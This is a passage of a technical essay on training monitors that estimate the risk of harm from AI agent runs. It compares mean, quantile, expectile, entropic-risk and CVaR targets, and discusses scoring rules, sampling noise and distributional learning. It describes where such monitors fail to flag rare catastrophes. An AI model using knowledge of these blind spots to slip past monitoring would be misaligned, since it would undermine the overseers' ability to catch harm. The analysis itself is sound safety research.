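With r = 0.5 and L = 100, the total loss over the million runs, including the constant, is 1,000 without alarms and 750 with the 500 reviews. Reviewing every run would result in a loss of 500,000.

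Now suppose that 1,000 of the almost safe runs reach prefix A, where a customer is certain to be annoyed, and that the 500 riskier runs are at prefix B. A monitor that predicts mean harm assigns all 500 reviews to A, which prevents 1,000 units of harm but none of the catastrophes from B. A monitor that predicts CVaR of the worst 5% assigns them all to B, which prevents five catastrophes on average but only 500 units of harm. An operator who finds the first result absurd can change either the training target or the 100 units of harm assigned to each catastrophe.

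### Estimates from few rollouts

These examples assume that the true probabilities are known, but in practice they have to be estimated. Suppose a developer labels prefix B by sampling 16 rollouts, as was done for ProbGuard. The chance that all 16 end harmlessly is 0.99^16, or about 85%, so the label is usually 0. In about 14% of cases, one rollout ends in catastrophe and the label is 6.25%. Sixteen harmless rollouts are weak evidence of safety, since they are compatible with any risk up to about 17% at the 95% confidence level.

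These labels are still unbiased, meaning they average 1% over many repetitions. If the training data contain many prefixes that the monitor treats like B, its best prediction for all of them is about 1%. The expected-value target therefore does not cause the monitor to ignore rare harm, but too little data can. If the risk is one in 10,000, even 1,000 similar prefixes with 16 rollouts each have a 20% chance of containing no catastrophe. The best fit to those labels is then 0, whether the target is the expected value, a quantile or CVaR.

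### Average scores and rare events

A developer may not notice that a monitor predicts 0% when it should predict 1%, because the usual measures of accuracy barely change. The expected Brier score is the variance of the outcome plus the square of the difference between the predicted and true probabilities.

When the true probability of a catastrophe is 1%, predicting 1% gives an expected squared error of 0.0099, and predicting 0 gives 0.0100. The difference of 0.0001 is the same as between predicting 50% and 51% when the true probability is 50%. Under log loss, the cross-entropy that many monitors minimize in training, a prediction of 0 instead has an infinite expected loss, because the loss is infinite whenever a catastrophe follows.

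| Prediction when the true risk is 1% | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss | Alarm at a 0.5% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010000 | infinite | no |
| 0.01% | 0.009998 | 0.092 | no |
| 1% | 0.009900 | 0.056 | yes |
| 2.5% | 0.010125 | 0.062 | yes |

The prediction of 2.5% has the worst Brier score in the table, although it is the only wrong prediction that leads to the right decision. *The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2004) gives similar examples from weather forecasting. For an event with a probability of one in 1,000, a forecast of 0 gets a better Brier score than a forecast of one in 400. Jewson calls such a forecast of 0 a failure and recommends replacing the Brier score with a score based on the likelihood, which ranks forecasts in the same order as log loss.

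*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) studies the same problem with a true probability of 0.001, chosen to resemble the estimated probability of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 0 beats every forecast above twice the true probability. The paper suggests that log loss may be better for alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths, and that the Brier score may suit tasks where overconfidence is less dangerous. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) also recommends log loss for telling very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

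The Brier score and log loss are both proper, meaning that the true probability has the best expected score, but they differ in which mistakes they penalize most. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes a simpler score for someone who acts at a fixed threshold θ. This score depends only on whether the prediction falls on the right side of θ, with penalties for false alarms and misses in the ratio θ to 1 − θ. Averaging it evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the Brier score, up to a constant factor. Predictions of 0 and 1% lead to different decisions only at thresholds below 1%, a hundredth of the range, so the Brier score hardly separates them. Log loss gives small thresholds much more weight, and a threshold of 0.1% counts about 250 times as much as one of 50%. An operator who already knows the threshold will be 0.5% can avoid the question of how to weight thresholds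 by scoring the monitor at that one alone.

The effect is even stronger in a large set of runs. In the example with a million runs, a monitor that gives every run the same risk, one in 100,000, cannot pick out any dangerous run. Yet its expected Brier score is only 0.5% worse than that of the monitor that gives each run its true probability. Its expected log loss is about a third worse.

Serafini and colleagues note that likelihood-based comparisons, such as those using log loss, have no upper limit and can depend heavily on a few observations. If a judge mistakenly labels one harmless run as a catastrophe, that run could outweigh thousands of good predictions in a monitor's log loss.

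No scoring rule can make up for too few events. Serafini and colleagues compare forecast probabilities of 0.001 and one third of that over 10,000 trials, using confidence intervals to decide whether the data favor either one. Under both the Brier and log scores, the data favor the higher forecast only if more than 12 events occur. If the higher forecast is exactly right, the expected number of events is ten, and more than 12 occur only about 21% of the time. The problem would be nearly the same with a million runs and ten expected catastrophes.

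Scoring forecasts is even harder when harm varies in degree. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that no proper score can reliably separate forecasts with different tails. A forecaster can mix a tiny share of a much heavier-tailed distribution into a perfect forecast. As that share shrinks, the expected score approaches the best possible value, but the tail remains too heavy. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens the result, and *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lists the problem as a limitation of its own method. These results concern the extreme tail and average scores, so they do not rule out useful checks at a particular level of harm.

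### The case for expected value

The strange ranking of A above B may come from the harm scores rather than the mean. If losing a company's records scores 100 and annoying a customer scores 2, the loss counts as much as 50 annoyed customers, an exchange few companies would accept. Raising the loss's score to 10,000 raises B's mean from 1 to 100, while A's stays at 2 and C's at 3. B's mean exceeds A's once the loss scores more than 200, and C's once it scores more than 300. An operator who would never accept a higher risk of catastrophe in return for fewer nuisances can rank runs by the probability of catastrophe, which is also an expected value.

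Decision theory offers a more general argument for using the mean. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if a person's choices between gambles meet a few conditions, outcomes can be scored so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average score. One condition, called independence, requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when each is mixed with the same chance of some third outcome. Operators who accept these conditions can use the mean if they measure harm on a suitable scale.

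CVaR violates the independence axiom, so a monitor that scores runs repeatedly can rank them inconsistently over time. Suppose every completion of prefix A ends with harm 2, while 1% of the completions of prefix B end with harm 100 and the rest are harmless. One run has an 8% chance of reaching A, another has an 8% chance of reaching B, and both otherwise end harmlessly. The first run's CVaR for the worst 5% of completions is 2, because more than 5% of its completions end with harm 2. The second run's is 0.08 × 100 / 5 = 1.6, because only 0.08% of its completions end with harm 100. If the runs reach A and B, their scores become 2 and 20, and the order reverses. If they reach neither, both scores fall to 0. The second run therefore starts with the lower score, even though its later score is higher in one case and equal in the other. The means keep the same order, with 0.16 and 0.08 at the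 start and 2 and 1 if the runs reach A and B.

This defense refutes the claim that averages cannot, in principle, account for catastrophe, but in practice it depends on a wide enough harm scale. If labelers rate harm from 0 to 5, the worst catastrophe can count for only five times as much as a harm rated 1. A monitor trained on the mean would rank a 10% chance of the worst catastrophe, with a mean of 0.5, below a minor harm that is certain to occur, with a mean of 1. Developers who use such ratings need to convert them to a wider scale before averaging them.

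### Disputed prices

People who disagree by several orders of magnitude about how bad a catastrophe is may still flag the same runs. In the example with a million runs, the 500 riskier runs deserve a review if a catastrophe is worse than the burden of 100 reviews, and the others deserve one only if it is worse than the burden of about 200,000. Everyone whose estimate falls between these figures would flag only the 500 riskier runs. Real risks are probably spread more evenly, in which case each increase in the estimate would add alarms.

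Developers can show how much the weight assigned to a catastrophe matters by repeating the analysis with several values. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate* (2026), a paper on allocating donor kidneys, compares the harm of wrongly moving a kidney out of the usual sequence with the harm of wrongly keeping it there. It lists seven ratios from 0.1 to 9, corresponding to thresholds from 91% down to 10%. Developers would need a far wider range for catastrophes.

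A tail target doesn't settle the dispute either, because someone has to choose how much of the tail to count. With the original harm scores, CVaR ranks C above B for the worst 5% and B above C for the worst 1%. Choosing 1% over 5% seems hard to justify without saying how much worse B's catastrophe is than C's outage. If that difference is stated as a number, people can argue about it directly.

### Heavy tails

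A single price for "a catastrophe" also assumes that catastrophes are roughly the same size. Taleb analyzes what goes wrong when they are not. A common shortcut is to choose a threshold K for disasters and multiply the probability of exceeding it by K. The correct contribution to the mean is that probability multiplied by the average size of the harms beyond K. With thin tails, such as those of the normal distribution, the two results become nearly equal as K grows. With a power-law tail, where the probability of exceeding x falls in proportion to x to the power of −a, the correct result is larger by a factor that approaches

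a / (a − 1).

This factor is 2 for a = 2 and about 7.7 for a = 1.15, a value Taleb uses as an illustration. It does not shrink as K grows, so disasters have no typical size. If B's 1% of bad completions caused harm of at least 100, with a tail of exactly this form and a = 1.15, B's mean harm would rise from 1 to about 7.7, the highest of the three prefixes. According to Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), making the tails heavier can lower the probability of an outcome more than one standard deviation from the mean while raising the contribution of such outcomes to the mean. A monitor trained on yes/no labels to predict only whether harm will cross a threshold could therefore give a lower score as the expected harm goes up.

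If a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and so is CVaR, because it averages the same extreme outcomes. Quantiles remain finite. It is unclear whether harm from AI agents has tails this heavy. The loss to one company is limited, but Taleb argues that quantities with a very high limit behave in practice as if they had none. A developer can avoid infinite averages by capping the harm score, but then every catastrophe above the cap gets the same score.

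### Noise in the estimate

A higher price does nothing to make rare harm easier to measure. To estimate B's mean from n independent rollouts with a relative standard error of e, a developer needs

n = (1 − p) / (p × e²).

The size of the catastrophe does not affect the number of samples needed, n, because it multiplies both the mean and the error. For p = 1% and a relative standard error of 10%, n is 9,900. For a risk of one in 10,000 and the same relative error, n is almost a million. These figures assume that all catastrophes are the same size. If their sizes follow a power-law tail with an exponent a of 2 or less, the variance is infinite and the formula does not apply.

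Suppose a developer scores B's catastrophe at 10,000 and samples 16 rollouts each from B and C. B's true mean is now 33 times C's, but C gets the higher label 69% of the time, because B's rollouts usually include no catastrophe and C's usually include at least one outage.

A tail target such as CVaR also requires about 9,900 rollouts, because B's CVaR is proportional to p as long as p is below the worst share, and so has the same relative error. Deciding whether to raise an alarm takes fewer rollouts than measuring the risk precisely. With 1,000 rollouts from B and a threshold of 0.5%, more than five rollouts end in catastrophe about 93% of the time, which correctly puts the estimate above the threshold. Even 1,000 rollouts per prefix would take a lot of compute for an agent in a realistic environment, so developers have to pool data from similar prefixes or sample more of the completions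 that are likely to go wrong.

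## What do quantile and other risk-sensitive losses teach a monitor?

Squared error and cross-entropy both train a monitor to predict the mean. A developer who prefers a tail target needs a loss that is minimized at that target. Such losses exist for quantiles, expectiles and the entropic risk. CVaR has no such loss of its own, but a monitor can learn it together with a quantile.

### The pinball loss

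A score f is at the 95% quantile when 95% of completions end with less harm and 5% with more. The pinball loss has its minimum at this balance. For a level τ and a final harm score y, it is

τ(y − f) if y ≥ f, and (1 − τ)(f − y) if y < f.

At the 95% level, an underestimate costs 0.95 per unit of harm and an overestimate costs 0.05. Let F(f) be the share of completions with harm of at most f. Raising f slightly adds 1 − τ per unit to the loss of the completions below it and removes τ per unit from the loss of those above it. The expected loss therefore has the slope

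(1 − τ)F(f) − τ(1 − F(f)) = F(f) − τ,

a derivation that *The Earth Mover's Pinball Loss* (2021) also gives. The loss falls as long as F(f) is below τ and rises once F(f) is above it, so the minimum is at the τ quantile.

On prefix C, 10% of completions end with harm 30 and the rest with harm 0. F(f) is 0.9 for every score from 0 up to 30, so at the 95% level the expected loss falls by 0.05 per unit of score. The loss is 2.85 at a score of 0, 2.70 at C's mean of 3, and 1.35 at 30, then rises to 1.85 at 40. Training therefore pushes the score to 30, which is C's 95% quantile. On prefix B, 1% of completions end with harm 100, so F(f) is 0.99 and the loss rises by 0.04 per unit as the score increases from 0. The 95% pinball loss therefore trains a monitor to give B a score of 0, despite the 1% chance of catastrophe.

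The same argument applies to a single monitor that scores many different prefixes. *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression* (2026), a remote sensing paper, restates the general theorem that the function returning each input's own quantile has the lowest expected pinball loss of all functions of the input.

A low pinball loss doesn't always mean that the score is close to the quantile. At the 90% level, the expected loss on C is 2.7 for every score from 0 to 30, so training doesn't favor any score in that range. Steinwart and Christmann (2011), in *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss*, prove limits on how far a nearly optimal score can be from the true quantile under mild assumptions about the distribution. Harm scores that take only a few values, as C's do, may not meet these assumptions.

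### Yes/no labels

The pinball loss is of little use when labelers record only whether harm occurred. If the probability of harm is p, the expected loss is a straight line with slope 1 − p − τ for scores between 0 and 1, so training pushes the score to 1 if p is above 1 − τ and to 0 if it is below.

Training at the 95% level in effect produces a classifier using a loss that weights a miss 19 times as heavily as a false alarm. A monitor that predicts p can raise the same alarms, and its operator can change the threshold later without retraining. Adding more quantile levels helps only a little, because it gives a coarse version of predicting p. For example, outputs for the 90%, 99% and 99.9% quantiles would sort prefixes into four bands of risk, separated at 10%, 1% and 0.1%.

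### Levels close to 1

Estimating high quantiles takes a lot of data because few rollouts exceed them. For a continuous distribution of harm, a developer needs 59 rollouts for a 95% chance that at least one exceeds the 95% quantile. The same chance requires 299 rollouts for the 99% quantile and 2,995 for the 99.9% quantile.

Estimating the quantile precisely takes more. In large samples, the standard error of a quantile estimated from n rollouts is approximately

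√(τ(1 − τ)/n) / density at the quantile.

Quantile estimates usually have larger errors toward the tail because the density falls there. Suppose harm follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10. With 100 rollouts, the standard error of the 95% quantile is about 4.4. Estimating the 99.9% quantile with the same standard error takes about 5,300 rollouts. Pooling similar prefixes reduces the number of rollouts needed from each, but the pooled data must still contain enough extreme outcomes. Estimating harms worse than any observed requires extrapolation.

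### Quantile crossing

A network with separate outputs for several quantiles can give inconsistent estimates, a problem called quantile crossing. For example, it may estimate the 90% quantile of harm as 25 and the 95% quantile as 20. These can't both be right, because if 95% of completions end with harm of at most 20, the 90% quantile is also at most 20. Crossing happens because each output has its own loss and its own errors, and it is most likely where data are scarce or the true quantiles are close together.

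Crossing matters for alarms because, with a threshold of 22, this monitor would raise an alarm based on its 90% output but not on its 95% output, which should be the more cautious of the two. *A Novel Smoothed Loss and Penalty Function for Noncrossing Composite Quantile Estimation* (2019) adds a penalty for crossing to a neural network's training loss. A developer can also sort the outputs, or have the network predict the lowest quantile and a series of nonnegative increases. The same problem arises on a larger scale in models that learn many quantiles at once.

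### Expectiles

Expectiles result from weighting squared errors in the way that the pinball loss weights absolute errors. The loss is τ(y − f)² for an underestimate and (1 − τ)(f − y)² for an overestimate. Its minimum is where

τ × E[max(0, Y − f)] = (1 − τ) × E[max(0, f − Y)].

At τ = 0.5 the expectile is the mean. At τ = 0.95, B's expectile f satisfies 0.95 × 0.01 × (100 − f) = 0.05 × 0.99 × f, so B scores about 16.1. C scores about 20.4, and A scores 2 because all of its completions end with harm 2. At τ = 0.99, B scores 50 and C scores 27.5. As τ rises, B's score passes A's at about 0.67 and C's at about 0.97.

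Unlike a quantile, an expectile reflects the size of the worst harms. If B's catastrophe were twice as bad, its expectile would double, while its 95% quantile would still be 0. But expectiles are hard to interpret, because a 95% expectile of 20.4 does not correspond to any stated share of completions.

With yes/no labels, the expectile loss is squared error with extra weight on harmful runs (19 times the weight of harmless runs at τ = 0.95), so changing the threshold could achieve the same effect.

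### Entropic risk

The entropic risk gives large harms exponentially more weight. Its formula is

(1/λ) × log E[exp(λY)],

where the positive number λ sets the degree of caution. As λ approaches 0, the entropic risk approaches the mean. At λ = 0.01, the scores are 2 for A, 1.7 for B and 3.4 for C, in the same order as the means. At λ = 0.1, they are 2, 54.0 and 10.7. B passes C at a λ of about 0.025.

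A monitor can learn the entropic risk with the loss

exp(λ(y − f)) − λ(y − f) − 1.

Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives E[exp(λ(Y − f))] = 1, and solving for f gives the formula above. A developer can also train the monitor to predict the mean of exp(λY) and then convert the result. Gneiting presents a principle, due to Kent Osband, that permits such conversions whenever they are one-to-one.

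Since the conversion does not change the order of the scores, ranking prefixes by entropic risk is the same as ranking them by the mean of exp(λY), which is an expected-value target on a stretched harm scale. On that scale, with λ = 0.1, B's catastrophe is about 100,000 times as bad as A's nuisance, instead of 50 times. Choosing λ therefore sets how much worse one harm counts than another, and it is easy to do this without noticing. A value of λ is meaningful only for a given harm scale, because doubling every harm score has the same effect on the ranking as doubling λ.

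### CVaR and the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

The usual way to optimize CVaR is a formula that R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stan Uryasev published in 2000. For the worst share α of completions,

CVaR = min over q of { q + E[max(0, Y − q)] / α }.

Uryasev's lecture slides, *Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR)*, explain that the smallest q that achieves the minimum is the quantile. For B and the worst 5%, q = 0 gives 0 + 0.01 × 100/0.05 = 20. Raising q by 1 adds 1 to the first term and removes only 0.2 from the second, so 20 is the minimum. For C, q = 0 gives 60, and the minimum is 30, at q = 30. For A, the best q and the CVaR are both 2.

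The expression in braces equals the mean plus 1/α times the expected pinball loss at level 1 − α. Finding the best q is therefore ordinary quantile regression. For C, the lowest expected pinball loss is 1.35, so the minimum of the expression is 3 + 1.35/0.05 = 30.

*The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) equivalently defines CVaR as the highest mean an adversary could produce by multiplying the probability of each completion by at most 1/α, with the probabilities still adding up to 1. For the worst 5%, the adversary can multiply each probability by up to 20. This could raise B's chance of catastrophe from 1% to 20%, which gives a mean of 20. For C, a tenfold increase already makes an outage certain, so the mean can't exceed 30.

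| Target | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 95% quantile | 2 | 0 | 30 |
| 95% expectile | 2 | 16.1 | 20.4 |
| 99% expectile | 2 | 50 | 27.5 |
| Entropic risk, λ = 0.01 | 2 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Entropic risk, λ = 0.1 | 2 | 54.0 | 10.7 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 2 | 20 | 30 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 2 | 100 | 30 |

Investors mainly use the formula to choose a portfolio with a low CVaR. Uryasev shows that they can optimize the portfolio and q at the same time. A monitor must instead report the CVaR of each prefix. Minimizing the formula over a whole training set gives the quantile of each prefix, but only the average CVaR across prefixes.

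The monitor therefore needs a second output. The developer first trains q with the pinball loss, then trains the second output with squared error on the label

q + max(0, y − q)/α.

If q is correct, the mean of these labels is CVaR. For B, with CVaR taken over the worst 5% of runs, the label is 0 in 99% of all runs and 2,000 in the rest, so the mean is 20. If q is wrong, the mean can only be too high, because CVaR is the minimum over all q. With q = 10, the mean for B would be 28. So a wrong q causes false alarms rather than misses, as long as the second output fits its labels well.

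Machine-learning researchers often use "CVaR" for a different objective, reducing a model's worst errors. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning*, for example, minimizes the CVaR of the model's losses over the data. With squared error as the loss, this does not train a model to predict the CVaR of outcomes. If the worst share were 5%, a monitor trained on C alone would settle on a score of 15, halfway between the two possible outcomes, whereas C's mean is 3 and its CVaR is 30.

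### Elicitability

Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if it alone minimizes the expected value of some loss. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) notes that the mean, quantiles and expectiles are all elicitable.

Gneiting proves that CVaR is not elicitable because it lacks a property that every elicitable quantity must have. If two distributions have the same value of an elicitable quantity, any mixture of them must have that value too. This is because the expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the expected losses under its parts, so a score that minimizes expected loss for both parts also minimizes it for the mixture.

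A numerical version of Gneiting's counterexample shows why no loss has CVaR as its minimizer. Suppose an agent edits files in one of two folders. In the archive folder, 95% of runs end with harm 0, 2.5% with harm 10 and 2.5% with harm 90. In the live folder, 95% end with harm 20 and 5% with harm 50. The CVaR of the worst 5% is 50 for each folder. If a monitor can't tell which folder the agent is in, and each is equally likely, the worst 5% of the mixture consists of 1.25% with harm 90, 2.5% with harm 50 and 1.25% with harm 20, which average 52.5. A loss with CVaR as its minimizer would be minimized at 50 for each folder, and therefore at 50 for the mixture, but the mixture's CVaR is 52.5.

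This makes testing difficult as well as training. If two monitors predict only CVaR, no loss can reliably rank them on new runs. Gneiting concluded that it was unclear how to compare such forecasts.

Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, solved much of this problem by proving that CVaR and its quantile are elicitable as a pair. They derived a whole family of suitable losses. For a quantile prediction q and a positive CVaR prediction c, one member of the family, restated for harm, is

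log c + (q + max(0, y − q)/α) / c.

For B with q = 0 and α = 5%, the expected loss is 20.0 if c is 1, about 4.0 if c is 20, and about 4.8 if c is 100. The minimum is at 20, the correct CVaR. This version has no minimum for prefixes that are always harmless, because the loss falls without limit as c approaches 0. A developer can avoid that by adding 1 to every harm score.

The theorem requires each distribution to have a unique quantile at the chosen level. B fails this condition only at exactly 99%, where every q from 0 to 100 is equally good. Fissler and Ziegel leave open which loss in the family works best in practice. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) proposes using these losses in Diebold–Mariano tests, which check whether two forecasters' average losses differ by more than chance would explain. A developer could compare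 two monitors this way, but only if both report the quantile along with CVaR.

*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) compares quantiles, CVaR and expectiles, and finds that only expectiles are both elicitable and coherent. Coherence requires, among other things, that the combined risk of two harms never exceed the sum of their separate risks. Quantiles violate this requirement. If two independent agents are both at prefix B, the 99% quantile of harm is 0 for each, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1.99%, so the 99% quantile of their combined harm is 100. An operator with many agents could therefore see a score of 0 for every agent even when a catastrophe somewhere was likely. The thesis still judges CVaR the most satisfactory of the three, because the joint loss removes the main objection to it.

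### False alarms and sample noise

Risk-sensitive losses magnify label errors as well as rare catastrophes. Suppose a judge model mistakenly assigns a harm of 100 to one in every 1,000 harmless runs. A prefix with no real risk then has a mean of 0.1, a CVaR of 2 for the worst 5% and 10 for the worst 1%, and a 99% expectile of about 9. Its entropic risk at λ = 0.1 is 31.4. The same errors raise C's entropic risk to 31.2, so the safe prefix ranks as riskier than C, which has a 10% chance of an outage.

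Quantiles are much less sensitive to such errors when the errors are rare enough. In this example, the 95% and 99% quantiles of the safe prefix are both 0. But the judge that produced ProbGuard's labels wrongly marked 5.8% of harmless responses as unsafe. If each of those errors counted as harm 100, the 95% quantile of every harmless prefix would be 100, and the monitor would flag them all.

Fissler and Ziegel report a dispute in finance over whether this robustness is a reason to prefer quantiles to CVaR. It is a doubtful advantage for monitors of rare catastrophes, because a 99% quantile is as insensitive to real catastrophes in one run per 1,000 as it is to mistaken labels at the same rate.

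Sampling noise also affects training, because neural networks usually learn from small random batches of examples. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (2019) points out that when the objective is the CVaR of the model's losses, only a fraction α of a batch contributes to each update, and the formula multiplies those contributions by 1/α. If α, the worst share, is 1% and each batch has 100 examples, an average batch has one example that contributes, with a weight of 100, and about 37% of batches have none. The paper proposes learning which examples are in the tail and sampling them more often.

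*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on learning from preferences, compares how difficult it is to estimate CVaR and entropic risk. With n examples, only about nα inform the CVaR of the worst share α, and the paper's error bound contains a factor of 1/α², which is 400 for the worst 5% and 10,000 for the worst 1%. The bound for entropic risk contains a constant that grows as exp(4λ). Both bounds show that more cautious risk measures need more data to estimate, though these are worst-case bounds and actual errors may be much smaller.

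### Outcome quantiles and belief quantiles

A quantile can describe either how a run may end or how unsure the monitor is about the probability of harm. Suppose the outcome is 1 if a run causes harm and 0 if it doesn't. One agent is about to perform a routine deletion, which is known to cause harm exactly 1% of the time. Another is about to run an unfamiliar script. Nine in ten such scripts are harmless, and one in ten causes harm 10% of the time, but the monitor can't tell them apart. In both cases, the overall probability of harm is 1% and the 95% quantile of the outcome is 0.

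The 95% quantile of the monitor's belief about the probability is 1% for the deletion and 10% for the script. The quantile is higher for the script because the monitor lacks information about it. More information could reduce that uncertainty, but it would not reduce the uncertainty about the deletion.

If an operator can only stop a run or let it continue, the belief quantile gives no reason to treat the two agents differently, because their expected harm is the same. The quantile becomes useful when the operator can also investigate. Suppose stopping a run is worthwhile only if the risk is above 2%. Inspecting the deletion would not change the operator's decision, but inspecting the script would reveal a 10% risk in one case out of ten, and the operator could then stop it.

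A high belief quantile is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it is not a tail target in the sense of CVaR. It does not depend on how severe the harm would be, and if the monitor's belief distribution puts all its weight on a 1% risk of catastrophe, every belief quantile is 1%.

When a monitor is trained with the pinball loss, the labels determine which kind of quantile it learns. It learns outcome quantiles if the labels are the harm scores of single runs. To learn belief quantiles, it would need labels that give the true probability of harm for each prefix. Nobody observes that probability, so developers have to estimate it from rollouts.

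### Belief quantiles for partial reasoning

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, trained a predictor of this kind for language models that solve math problems. They started from process reward models, which score each step of a partial solution. Developers often interpret such a score as the probability that the solution will end correctly. They found that the scores often overestimate this probability, especially for weaker language models and harder problems. If a wrong answer is treated as the harm, the scores underestimate the risk.

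For the training data, six language models each wrote eight solutions per problem for 500 problems. The researchers sampled eight rollouts from every prefix of these solutions and labeled the prefix with the share that reached the right answer. They replaced the reward model's single output with three, for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability, and trained them with the average of three pinball losses. All three outputs started at the original model's score. The 10% quantile of the success probability is the cautious estimate and corresponds to the 90% quantile of the failure probability.

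The researchers wanted to decide how many times a language model should attempt a problem. If each attempt fails independently with probability r, the number of attempts needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is

log(0.01) / log(r).

They argue that a monitor trained to predict the mean of r, the probability that an attempt fails, would allow too few attempts for many problems. Suppose that half of the problems that look alike to the monitor have a failure probability of 0.5 and the other half 0.9. The mean is 0.7, so the monitor would allow 13 attempts, which is enough for a 99% chance of at least one success at that failure probability. On the harder problems, 13 attempts give only about a 75% chance. The 90% quantile of r is 0.9, so a monitor trained to predict that quantile would allow 44 attempts, enough to reach 99% on both halves. The argument is sound if the goal is to reach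 99% on nearly every problem, but an operator who wanted to minimize a weighted sum of attempts and failures might choose differently.

Calibration improved in most of their tests. The researchers compared the median output with the share of successful rollouts on 500 problems similar to the training data (MATH500) and 60 harder ones from a mathematics competition (AIME). With their main reward model, Brier scores fell from 0.10–0.24 to 0.07–0.13 on MATH500 and from 0.19–0.41 to 0.003–0.08 on AIME. Expected calibration error also fell in all 12 combinations of language model and problem set. A variant of this measure that weights every bin of predictions equally rose slightly in two of them, from 0.098 to 0.123 and from 0.110 to 0.113.

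The best Brier score, 0.003, was for a language model that solves only 0.4% of the AIME problems, so a monitor that always predicted failure would also score well. Park and colleagues warn that measures based on bins can reward a predictor that gives the same average answer for every input.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the quantile loss. The researchers' method generally did better than three standard ways of rescaling a finished score, but they did not train the same network on the same rollouts with squared error or cross-entropy, which would have isolated the effect of the loss. They also did not report how often the true success probability was above the predicted 10% quantile, which should be about 90% of the time.

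In their test of adaptive sampling on MATH500, the system with the cautious quantile used between 23% and 64% of a fixed budget of 64 attempts per problem, and its accuracy was 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points lower than with the full budget. On AIME it used between 91% and 100% of the budget. When most problems are hard, the cautious quantile leads to extra attempts on nearly all of them, much as a cautious monitor would raise alarms on nearly every run. Even the least cautious of the three quantiles often gave reasonably high accuracy with far fewer attempts.

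Eight rollouts per prefix are too few to apply this method to rare catastrophes. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the observed shares may be noisy, and the pinball loss treats this noise as uncertainty about the probability. If a prefix is known to fail exactly half the time, the 90% quantile of the failure share in eight rollouts is 75%. When harm is rare, the error is dangerous because the quantile can fall below the true risk. At a known risk of 1%, all eight rollouts are harmless 92% of the time, so the 90% quantile of the share is 0. That quantile is 0 for any known risk up to about 1.3%, and the median is 0 for any known risk up to about 8%. A monitor trained on the mean would still learn the 1% risk, given enough similar prefixes. With 1,000 rollouts per prefix, the 90% quantile at the same 1% risk would be about 1.4%.

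## Can a monitor learn the whole distribution of outcomes?

A monitor trained to predict only the 95% quantile of harm scores cannot later estimate the 99% quantile or the CVaR of the worst 1%. A developer can instead train it to predict the whole distribution, and the operator can choose a summary afterwards. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this distributional value learning. They developed it for agents that play Atari games, and since 2025 several groups have applied it to language models.

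### The distributional Bellman equation

Temporal-difference learning fits each predicted mean to the one that follows it. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, do the same with distributions. Let Z(x, a) be the random total reward that an agent collects after taking action a in state x. Their distributional Bellman equation is

Z(x, a) =ᴰ R(x, a) + γ Z(X′, A′),

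where R is the immediate reward, X′ and A′ are the next state and action, and =ᴰ means that both sides have the same distribution. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. A monitor has little reason to discount, since with γ = 0.99 a catastrophe 500 steps away would count for less than 1% of its harm. Without discounting, and with c for the harm done at step t, the equation for a prefix h becomes

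Z(h_t) =ᴰ c_t + Z(h_{t+1}).

If a judge scores only the finished run, c is 0 until the last step. The distribution for a prefix is then a mixture of the distributions for the prefixes that can follow it, weighted by how likely each prefix is to come next. Suppose 1% of runs that continue from prefix B end with harm 100 and the rest end with harm 0. In 2% of these runs, the agent next asks for permission to delete files. Half of the runs with that request end with harm 100, and all runs without it end with harm 0. Weighting the distribution with the request by 2% and the distribution without it by 98% gives a 1% probability of harm 100, which matches the distribution for B.

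Bellemare and Dabney's group proved that repeated updates of this kind converge to the true distribution if the discount factor is below 1 and the agent's behavior stays fixed. Convergence can fail when the agent keeps changing its actions to improve its expected reward. A monitor that scores one fixed version of an agent has the easier case, because the agent's behavior doesn't change.

### Fixed harm levels or fixed probabilities

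A network can't output an arbitrary distribution, so it outputs a simplified one. C51, an algorithm by Bellemare and colleagues, uses 51 evenly spaced outcomes and learns a probability for each. On a harm scale from 0 to 100, these levels would be 0, 2, 4 and so on. To make a training label, the algorithm takes the predicted distribution for the next state and shifts it by the immediate reward. If a shifted value falls between two levels, the algorithm splits its probability between them, so half the probability of a harm of 3 goes to 2 and half to 4. Training then reduces the cross-entropy between the current prediction and this label.

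With cross-entropy, the target for each of the 51 outputs is the probability of its own harm level, so the monitor learns 51 expected values. An operator can compute any summary of the distribution from them. The mean is the sum of each level times its probability. To find the 95% quantile, the operator adds up probabilities from the lowest level until they reach 95%. CVaR is the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. For B, these calculations give the correct mean of 1, quantile of 0 and CVaR of 20.

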